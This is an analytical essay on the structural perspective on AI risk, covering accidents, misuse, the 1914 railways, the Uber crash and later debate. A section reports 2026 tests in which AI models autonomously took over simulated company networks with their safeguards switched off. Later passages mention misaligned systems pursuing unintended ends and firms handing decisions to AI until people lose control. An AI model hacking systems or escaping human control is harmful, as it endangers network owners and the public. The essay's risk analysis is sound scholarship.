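# Accident, Misuse and Structure: Zwetsloot and Dafoe's Account of Where AI Risk Comes From

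## The 2019 essay and the two-way division it challenged

Artificial intelligence can cause harm because someone deliberately misuses it, or because a system does something its makers did not intend. The structural perspective on AI risk adds that a new technology can also lead to harm by changing the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, even when nobody misuses it and everything works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for this perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay published on 11 February 2019 by Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. They wanted analysts to use it alongside the older perspectives of misuse and accident.

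Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale with a research fellowship at Georgetown University. Allan Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford, where he directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) had set out a research agenda for that young field half a year earlier. The essay's key word, "structure", comes from social science, where it means the conditions people act under, while "agency" means what individuals choose to do.

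### Accidents and misuse

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from poorly designed AI systems. Their example was a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because the quickest path runs through it. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. It might throw out somebody's phone because people can only occasionally check its judgement about what is rubbish. It might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out new actions, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. In each case the fault lies in how people specified, supervised or trained the robot, and Amodei and colleagues looked for technical remedies.

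Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with misuse. The 26 contributors, Dafoe among them, considered only cases in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security, such as automated hacking, weaponised consumer drones and targeted propaganda. They deliberately left out threats that arise when people who mean no harm react to one another. Rival developers might each cut back on safety to keep up, in a race to the bottom, or autonomous weapons might act so fast that nobody can stop a conflict from escalating. Brundage and colleagues called these threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them for further study, and Dafoe wrote about them a year later.

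Neither group claimed that its subject was the whole of AI risk, but in writing for general readers the two subjects could easily be mistaken for a complete list. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction from a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes two scenarios as the most likely: somebody programs an AI to do something devastating, or an AI does harm unintentionally. It places an AI arms race under the first, even though the worry is that such a race could "inadvertently" lead to war. This is odd, since nobody programs an inadvertent war. Such a war need not involve a malfunction either.

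### The argument

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly with intent to harm, and accident risk as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. They first object that both views tend to focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and earlier steps may be better places to intervene.

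This is a little harsh as a description of the misuse literature. Brundage and colleagues wanted to explore risk assessment before researchers publish, licences for access to AI systems, and a stronger culture of responsibility in the field, all of which would take effect well before any attack.

The second complaint is more central to the argument. People who think in terms of misuse imagine changing a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while those who think in terms of accidents imagine a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that one agent's better conduct would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reply that in many situations the level of risk "would basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently. They don't name the underlying question, so this report uses the term "one-agent test": would the risk fall much if a single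 person or organisation behaved differently? When the answer is no, they want analysts to look at structure, meaning the incentives, institutions and competitive surroundings in which people make decisions.

The two complaints are separable. A long chain of causes can still include one person who could have broken it. Looking further back is good advice in such a case, but the harm still depends on that person's choice.

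Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. If one skier stays at home, another skier or a gust of wind will probably set off the loaded slope instead. The comparison assumes that there are many possible triggers. Robert Jervis, a scholar of international politics, describes a similar thought from his classroom. He teaches new students the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, though both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Occasionally a student asks, "Who put the people in this situation?"

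To find out how a technology steepens the slope, Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a set of diagnostic questions:

- Does it make defensive actions look like offensive ones, so that others cannot tell a cautious state from an aggressive one?
- Does it produce capabilities with both peaceful and harmful uses that could spread easily?
- Does it add to uncertainty or misunderstanding?
- Does it open new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance?
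- Does it make competition appear more winner-take-all?

In slides for a talk, Dafoe (2019) took an even broader view, listing eight "structural sources of risk" alongside accidents and misuse. The list includes competitive incentives, irreversible achievements, unclear responsibility and the highly technical nature of the subject. Some of these are features of the problem more than of anyone's incentives. The slide's heading, "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence", already sounds like the name of a category, whereas the essay mostly uses "structural" to describe a perspective.

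AI and structure influence each other. First, AI may change the surroundings so that even careful and well-meaning people face pressure to make dangerous choices. The essay's main examples are nuclear deterrence and cyber operations, where a state that fears losing its forces or its networks has reason to act early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention markets moving towards monopoly, firms replacing workers with machines, and the loss of privacy as data becomes easier to collect and sell. None of these requires an accident or an obvious misuse.

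Structure also affects AI. Existing pressures, such as competition, may lead people to build or use AI less safely, so an event that looks like a plain accident can have causes outside the machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which they trace partly to commercial and career pressure on the engineers. The structural perspective therefore applies to accidents and misuse as well, and is more than an extra category for leftover risks.

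### The railways of 1914

The essay's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, explains how railways are supposed to have contributed to it. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to send most of its army west by rail, defeat France, and then carry troops east. The plan could succeed only if Germany mobilised faster than its enemies. Each power therefore had a reason to mobilise first, and once one had begun, the others had to follow or risk defeat. The train movements were so tightly timed that generals could hardly halt or redirect them. Governments that wanted only to protect themselves could therefore end up in a general war even if the railways worked as intended. Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for Britain's National Archives, quotes the best-known statement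 of the idea, the historian A. J. P. Taylor's remark that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

Many historians reject this. Gavin himself concludes that "Railways did not cause World War I" and that political rivalries did. *The New History of World War I* (Lieber, 2007) argues that German leaders knowingly provoked the war to dominate the continent and never lost control of events. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagree among themselves in the scholarly forum *New Light on 1914?*. Marc Trachtenberg thinks it largely correct that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process that might have produced a settlement. But he warns against taking this point too far, since the governments sought a settlement only because of the danger of war. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia.

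This is a dispute about the one-agent test. If Lieber and Copeland are right, a different government in Berlin would have meant no world war that summer, and the case is one of deliberate wrongdoing, whereas if Taylor is right, replacing one cabinet would have changed little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still debate the railways' importance. They need the story only to show that such a thing is possible, which is all it can show. The case also suggests that the test is hard to apply, since historians with a century of hindsight and open archives still cannot agree on the answer. Neiberg's *Rethinking the "Lessons" of the First World War* (2018), also published in Lawfare, eight months before the essay, warned that people often go to the past for lessons they already believe.

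Two findings from this literature improve the illustration, whichever side is right about Germany. Van Evera (1984) points out that railways increasingly favoured defenders, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would have the advantage. Beliefs about a technology can therefore push people towards danger, which is perhaps why the question about winner-take-all competition concerns how things appear. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, finds that by 1913 the powers were arming in response to international politics more than to new technology. France and Russia agreed that year on a railway programme that would have brought Russian divisions to their deployment zone up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. The railways sharpened the rivalry but were equally a product of it, so influence ran in both of the directions the essay describes.

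### How much difference can one agent make?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assert that changing one agent often leaves the risk about the same, but they do not say when. To illustrate with invented numbers, which are not estimates of AI risk, suppose that ten independent actors each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Removing one actor, or making that actor perfectly safe, still leaves a risk of about 61%. Halving every actor's chance instead lowers the risk to about 40%.

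| Invented case | Risk at the start | Riskiest actor removed | Every actor's chance halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actors at 10% each | 65% | 61% | 40% |
| Two actors at 10% each | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| One actor at 50%, nine at 1% each | 54% | 9% | 28% |

The first row makes the case for collective measures look a little stronger than it is, because halving ten actors' chances is a much bigger change than removing one actor. Removing five of the ten would leave a risk of 41%, almost the same as halving everyone's chances. The row does show that one agent among many equals accounts for a small share of the danger.

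The claim fails with only two actors, since removing one cuts the risk nearly in half. It fails by a wider margin in the last row, where one of the ten actors is reckless. Dealing with that actor reduces the total risk more than a rule that halves everyone's risk, so the right policy would target that actor. The claim therefore holds only if there are many actors and the risk is spread fairly evenly among them.

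The essay's position could instead rest on replacement. If a company withdraws and its staff, money and customers go to a rival that takes the same chances, the number of actors and the risk stay the same, whether the field has ten members or two. This is probably the better defence, because serious competition in AI or in arms often involves only a few parties. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who made a similar point. Work thought that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". A state in that position can fully understand the accident risk and still feel that it has to accept it.

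Competitors also react to one another, but the arithmetic treats them as independent. This can weaken the essay's claim, because if one developer slows down and its rivals then feel safe enough to take more care, that developer has lowered the total risk by more than its own share. In the first row, if the nine remaining actors respond by going from 10% to 8% each, the risk falls to 53% instead of 61%. Whether restraint spreads like this or leaves room for someone else depends on the particular competition, and can't be determined from the number of actors alone.

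### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first recommendation was that social scientists and historians join the work on AI risk, because many of them spend their careers studying how bad outcomes, "from climate change to segregation to war", come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. People worried about misuse were already drawing on experts in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, and people worried about accidents were turning to machine learning scientists and engineers. Many initiatives also included ethicists. But outside economics, few social scientists had paid much attention to AI, and those who took it up would need technical colleagues to explain what the systems could do.

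The second was to spend more time creating or adapting collective norms and institutions. Many "AI for good" efforts at the time worked within one company or one country, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought suitable for a problem like accidental bias in an algorithm. They argued that where the situation itself rewards risky action, coordinating a change in everyone's behaviour is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and liability, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack resources and expertise. Between countries, no higher authority can impose even a good scheme.

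Gavin's reading of 1914 gives this recommendation some support, whether or not railways caused the war. Railways had shortened the time for decisions, and Europe had few institutions where adversaries could explain themselves or allies could compare plans. Gavin writes that better institutions might not have removed the political tensions but might have kept them from growing into a great-power war.

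Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that such institutions are hard to build. The parties need a similar enough definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor those lines, and the political means to punish violations credibly. Even then, success is not guaranteed. They cite two encouraging examples, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences from 1972, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They add that nations held off the dangers in such cases "at least for a while", a fair qualification because the United States left the missile treaty in 2002. They recommend starting early, in what they call "a time of relative calm and stability", so that governments would not have to argue about how to deliberate once the risks were close.

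## How the essay's main examples have held up

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote nine months before investigators published their final report on the Uber crash, and seven years before AI models began taking over simulated company networks unaided. Readers can now check the essay's examples against later evidence, though there is much more of it on cars and hacking than on nuclear weapons.

### The Uber crash

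On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's self-driving unit was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The unit had equipped the car with its own driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators at first blamed a brittle vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

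*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | It continued at 44 mph |
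| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
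| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | An alarm sounded as the software started a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber's software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

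Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right about the early detection but wrong to play down the vision system. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's data, the car had about 22 metres left when the software recognised the danger. With braking capped at the limit Uber had set for the software, it needed about 27 metres to stop. The brakes could have stopped it in about 21 metres, but only at full force and with no delay.

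The essay also treats Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's as one system. Volvo's factory-fitted braking turned off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

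Uber's own emergency braking was still on but restricted. After the one-second pause, it would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would just make one less severe. Uber said the pause was a precaution against false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This explanation is similar to the fear of oversensitive braking described in the essay, but it doesn't mention looking bad beside competitors.

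The essay leaves out the operator. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

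By the one-agent test, the operator's phone use looks like a plain case of individual failure, but a different operator might well have been looking at a phone too. The NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of supervising a machine that rarely fails, and says that people are very poor at such supervision. In less than a year, Uber's infrequent video checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones.

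Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, which it said allowed it to run more test vehicles. This is the closest the NTSB's account comes to describing commercial pressure. The findings and the statement of probable cause mention neither the new chief executive nor rival firms, so the evidence for their role is still the reports Zwetsloot and Dafoe relied on. The omission does not refute those reports, since the investigators were looking for safety failures and not for worries about careers.

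Public oversight was also weak. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with an operator on board, and the NTSB named the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. The federal regulator invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them. Sixteen had submitted one by late 2019, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

All this supports the essay's broader claim that an apparent machine failure can have causes well outside the machine. It gives less support to the idea that competition left Uber no choice. The incentives made unsafe choices attractive, but Uber could have refused them without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Within nine months of the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second pause, brought back the second operator and installed cameras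 that raised an alarm when a driver looked away. Testing was slower with these precautions, though. Uber restarted on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, after previously testing at up to 45 mph.

### Do markets punish unsafe firms?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that existing institutions can handle such pressure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, citing garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. They argue that firms neglect safety when others bear the cost, and that inspections, liability and labelling can end the race by making firms bear it themselves.

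Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry in safety. Cruise expanded aggressively, had its licence revoked and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, also aggressive, was facing lawsuits and regulators, and the outcome was still open. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success is causal.

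Four firms are a small sample, and one of them had no result yet. Uber is also a doubtful case. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account is correct, Uber's chief executive was considering cuts because of poor market prospects before anyone had died. Commercial weakness could then have caused both the risk-taking and the eventual sale, since a unit at risk of being cut has more reason to take risks than a secure one. Cruise is better evidence, because the loss of its licence was a direct penalty and helps explain why it fell behind.

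The penalties also came late. Uber suspended its road tests the day after the fatal crash, and Arizona's governor ordered an end to its testing rights a week later. But by the time of the NTSB report, Arizona had not changed its rules, so other companies could still test there as Uber had. Their incentives were much the same as before, apart from the warning they could take from Uber's case.

Even that depends on people being able to trace the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point to social media as a contrary case. TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because researchers still dispute what harm the feeds do. Harm from a car crash is easier to trace because the time, the place and the car's manufacturer are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble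 social media, so the record of self-driving firms can't be generalized to all AI.

They see little reason for countries to race each other in deploying unsafe AI, because accidents mostly hurt a country's own people. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. But this argument covers only accidents, so it doesn't address cyberattacks on foreign countries, and they leave out military AI altogether. Those are the two fields in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe most feared AI's effect on structure.

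### Nuclear forces and the fear of losing them

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. States protect this ability by hiding submarines at sea, moving missiles on trucks and guarding the systems that carry orders. An enemy that expects retaliation gains nothing by attacking first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that analysts worried AI, combined with other new technologies, could process enough sensor data to make these hidden forces possible to find and destroy.

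A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why better tracking of a rival's weapons would create pressure to attack. Suppose a government expects 100 units of damage if its rival strikes first, and none if peace holds. If all the rival's weapons would survive an attack, striking first also leads to about 100 units of damage from retaliation, so it makes sense only when an enemy attack is practically certain. Now suppose that better tracking would let the government destroy half of those weapons, and that damage falls in proportion. Striking first then leads to 50 units of damage, which is better than waiting if the chance of an enemy attack is above 50%. If the government could destroy nine-tenths of the weapons, that threshold would drop to 10%.

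The rival can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack, which gives the first government more reason to expect one too. This can happen even if no AI system would take part in the fighting. A state that doesn't want to strike may still respond by dispersing its missiles, raising its alert level or letting lower-ranking commanders order a launch, and its enemy could mistake any of these for preparations to attack.

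The argument is sound if AI reveals where the weapons are, or if governments come to believe that it does. The possibility is worth taking seriously because finding missile trucks in satellite images, or submarines in sound recordings, means picking faint patterns out of more data than human analysts can examine, and machine learning is well suited to that.

There are also good reasons for doubt. Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, and no software can recover a signal that the sensors never picked up. Locations also go out of date. A truck travelling at 40 km/h can move 20 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight. The attacker also has to find nearly everything at once. If it has an independent 90% chance of destroying each of four submarines, at least one survives about a third of the time. The defender can use AI too, for example to plan movements and decoys.

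Which side is right depends largely on sensors and tracking records that governments keep secret. Narayanan and Kapoor give classified capabilities as one reason for leaving military AI out of their analysis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that it "remains to be seen" how plausible the scenario is. The example is therefore a mechanism that could work, but it has no public record like the one from the Uber crash. The technology may not have to improve much for the scenario to become dangerous, because fear can grow faster than the technology, as European beliefs about the advantage of attacking did before 1914.

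### Hacking and the cybersecurity dilemma

The "cybersecurity dilemma" is a similar problem in computer networks. A state that wants to learn a rival's plans, or to be able to respond in a crisis, has reason to break into the rival's networks beforehand, because finding a way in can take a long time. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it cannot easily tell whether the purpose is spying or preparing an attack, since both begin with the same access. It may then break into the first state's networks in return, or escalate quickly once a crisis begins. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that many people expected AI to strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would make the dilemma worse.

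AI has since become much better at cyberattacks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them on turning a known software flaw into a working attack. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

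In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went further and tested whether models could take over a whole network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security review of its design and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A real target would be harder, because AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In separate tests using real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the closely related GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, but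 none of the "Elite" ones.

These results confirm the part of the 2019 prediction about attackers. They do not establish that attackers have gained more than defenders, partly because testers have mostly measured attack. Only one of the tests in Epoch AI's index deals specifically with defence. The same skills also help software owners find flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase is probably due to Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software. Still, once an owner has found and fixed a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against users who install the fix.

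The predicted disaster had not happened by May, when Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were calmer than governments. But the essay's claim was about how states behave, and a month without a wave of criminal hacking is weak evidence for or against it.

Governments' public response has been defensive. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it as an admission that nobody can now keep these capabilities in well-meaning hands. One of the essay's diagnostic questions concerns this problem of dual-use capabilities that spread easily. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in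 five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the December test. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip summarises the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that states have also begun to use AI in partly autonomous attacks.

None of this is evidence of pre-emption. A state may attack to steal secrets or money, whereas in the cybersecurity dilemma it breaks in because it fears what a rival will do. To confirm the prediction, researchers would need signs that AI is leading governments to enter each other's networks earlier or escalate sooner. States hide such operations and seldom explain their motives, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that AI isn't creating this pressure.

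Better hacking could weaken one cause of the dilemma. A state that can break into a network within hours has less need to do so months before a crisis in case it wants access later. Faster defence could have the opposite effect, because a state that expects to lose its hidden access next week has a reason to use it now. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly real defenders detect intruders and repair their systems. AISI's test could not measure this because its network had no defenders.

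## 2020 to 2023: adoption, clarification and dispute

### The combustion engine and general purpose technologies

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first examples came mostly from war, hacking and one car crash. In September 2020 Dafoe published another essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, with a more everyday example, the combustion engine. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, and Dafoe finds it hard to trace these effects to malice or negligence by any one person or group. That is truer of sprawl and climate change than of bombing, which governments planned and ordered, but bombing still partly fits because no single government could have kept the engine out of warfare by abstaining.

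Dafoe describes three pictures of advanced AI. In the first, a single system becomes far more capable than any human. In the second, there is an ecology of AI systems, some resembling agents and others resembling services or companies. In the third, AI is a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which changes many parts of society even if no individual system is especially powerful. Structural risks show up most clearly in this third picture. If the danger comes from one superintelligent system, it makes sense to focus on the few laboratories likely to build it, and one laboratory's caution could matter enormously. But if AI changes surveillance, labour markets and weapons all at once, both the danger and the chances to reduce it are spread across many more places.

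Dafoe's chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022) helps explain how AI, as a general purpose technology, can affect structure and do harm without a culprit. A general purpose technology provides a valuable input to many processes and makes other important inventions possible. In doing so, it moves wealth and power between groups. The losers are often hard to identify in advance, so people can't easily insure against the losses or agree on compensation. Those who expect to lose may resist, with effects that range from minor protective rules to revolutions. Governments want the technology for their armed forces, and its peaceful and military uses are hard to separate, which makes arms control especially difficult.

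### Value erosion

The same chapter sorts extreme risks into four clusters. Three are familiar: inequality and authoritarianism, great-power war, and the control of powerful AI systems. The fourth, "value erosion from competition", extends the 2019 essay's argument about safety to anything else people value, if giving it up helps someone compete. The chapter's examples include privacy, equality and sustainability. Dafoe later said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a group that gains an advantage eventually forces the others to copy it or lose their resources to it. In the long run, whatever competes best could come to shape the future, whether or not it is good for anyone.

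A reader of the 2020 essay objected that competition often makes products safer. The reader argued that makers of cars and baby goods advertise safety because customers will pay for it, and that when a product is less safe, customers have usually decided that more safety isn't worth the price. Someone else pointed out how long carmakers took to make seat belts standard, and the reader replied that only 2% of Ford's buyers had paid $27 for them when they were optional. The reader also thought privacy was a bad example, because much of the damage came from governments, which face little direct competition, and from consumers who gave up privacy for cheaper services. The reader still expected competition to make AI less safe, but only because unsafe AI endangers people other than its developers and their customers.

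Dafoe replied that the safety in question was the developer's and perhaps the world's, not the customer's. Competition will encourage safety where it helps a competitor win, but the part of safety that does not help anyone win will suffer. Dafoe also defined competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with its effort when its rival's effort stays the same. The slope is flat in a lottery and for a competitor so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference, but it can be very steep between close rivals.

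A standard model of contests shows what follows from this definition. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Dafoe's reply. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), where r measures how strongly spending affects the result. When both spend x, one more unit of spending raises the spender's chance of winning by about r/(4x), which is worth 25r/x. Each keeps spending until the last unit is worth 1, so each spends 25r.

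| Strength of effort (r) | Each rival spends | Each rival's chance of winning | Average prize minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 50% | 40 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

Suppose the rivals would otherwise have spent this money on precautions that don't help them win. They give up five times as much spending on precautions when r is 2 as when it is 0.4, and neither gains anything, since each still wins half the time. This happens even if nobody outside the contest is at risk, which supports Dafoe against the objector, although harm to outsiders would make the result much worse.

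The model also bears on the one-agent test. With r at 2, a rival that secretly cut its spending from 50 to 25 would win only 20% of the time, so it would save 25 but lose 30 in expected prize money. If the other rival could see the cut and count on it to last, however, its best response would be to cut its own spending to about 40. The first would then win about 28% of the time and come out slightly ahead. One party's restraint can therefore lead others to hold back even in a fierce contest, but only if they can verify it.

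Dafoe's reply makes the claim easier to defend, partly by making it less informative. If "safety" means only the part of safety that doesn't help anyone win, competitors will neglect it almost by definition, and the important question is how large that part is. It may be fairly small for self-driving cars, where a company can lose its licence, as Cruise did. It could be very large for a danger that falls on everyone, or one that appears only after somebody has won.

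### Comparing structural risks with misalignment

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the 2020 essay in an alignment research newsletter and tried to compare the risks it described with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends its developer did not intend. Shah estimated a 10% chance that misalignment would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing to prevent it. Shah found structural risks harder to estimate but was inclined to give them a similar probability.

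On that estimate, the choice between working on misalignment and working on structural risks depends on where extra work does more good. Within effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, Shah thought that perhaps ten to a hundred times as much effort was going into misalignment. This favours work on structural risks. But Shah also expected each unit of work on misalignment to achieve more, because misalignment is a single technical problem, whereas structural risks call for many kinds of expertise. Shah was unsure which to recommend to someone with technical skills, and leaned towards governance for a generalist.

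The researcher Andrew Critch was much more worried about interactions among many AI systems and many people. He argued that companies have a commercial reason to make a system do what its user wants, but that nobody has the job of preventing harm that comes from many parties at once. Shah's summary gives the example of a huge medical bill that arrives because nobody filled out an authorisation form, though the patient, the doctor's office and others could each have prevented it. Shah found this argument less persuasive for extinction, because regulators and national security agencies already have the job of preventing disasters on that scale.

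These estimates are personal judgements, and they assume that the two kinds of risk can be counted separately. If a race leads a company to release a misaligned system that it would otherwise have tested for another year, the resulting disaster could be counted as either kind.

### A perspective or a category?

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone addressed this confusion in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They treat structure primarily as a perspective, as the 2019 essay does. They add that since anyone can view any risk this way, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

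Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. Better engineering alone would lower the chance to 2%, and less competition alone would lower it to 4%. These reductions, of 8 and 6 percentage points, add up to more than the whole risk because in some cases either remedy would be enough to prevent the disaster. There is therefore no fixed share of the risk to assign to structure, but the remedies can still be compared.

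Clarke and Whittlestone accept that someone could define structural risk as a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important. They ask only that people who do this say so, and warn that the boundaries would be vague. Many of the essay's cases would also fall under accident or misuse. The Uber crash was partly an accident, and if researchers publish a language model to build their reputations and propagandists then use it, the result is also misuse. But some cases are neither accident nor misuse. For example, competent companies with good intentions might hand over more and more decisions to AI because that is the only way to stay competitive, until people no longer control the outcome.

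Clarke later came to think that even this sorting mostly added confusing abstraction. In Clarke's view, things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and the important thing is to keep all three in mind. That advice keeps most of the 2019 essay's content but omits the claim that most affects policy, which is that one agent's better conduct may make no difference.

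### Krueger's attack on "accident versus misuse"

Krueger (2023), who wanted more structural thinking, made the sharpest criticism of the older vocabulary. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) argued that both words misdescribe how AI would probably cause an existential catastrophe. "Misuse" suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. "Accident" suggests something that nobody could have predicted, and so excuses the developers. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger objected mainly to presenting the two words as the only options.

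Krueger considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, "like climate change", and recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's piece as a primer. But a majority is a proportion, and they had said that claims about proportions make no sense without a definition.

Krueger had already objected, in a comment on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's piece, to describing the Uber crash as an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Krueger preferred a legal scale with several steps between intent and accident. The examples in the table are invented.

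| Step | What the person knew or wanted | Example: an AI system causes a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | The developer built it to cut the power |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | The developer wanted something else but knew the power would fail |
| Recklessness | Knew that the harm might follow | Tests showed a risk, and the developer released it anyway |
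| Negligence | Should have known | The developer skipped tests that would have shown the risk |
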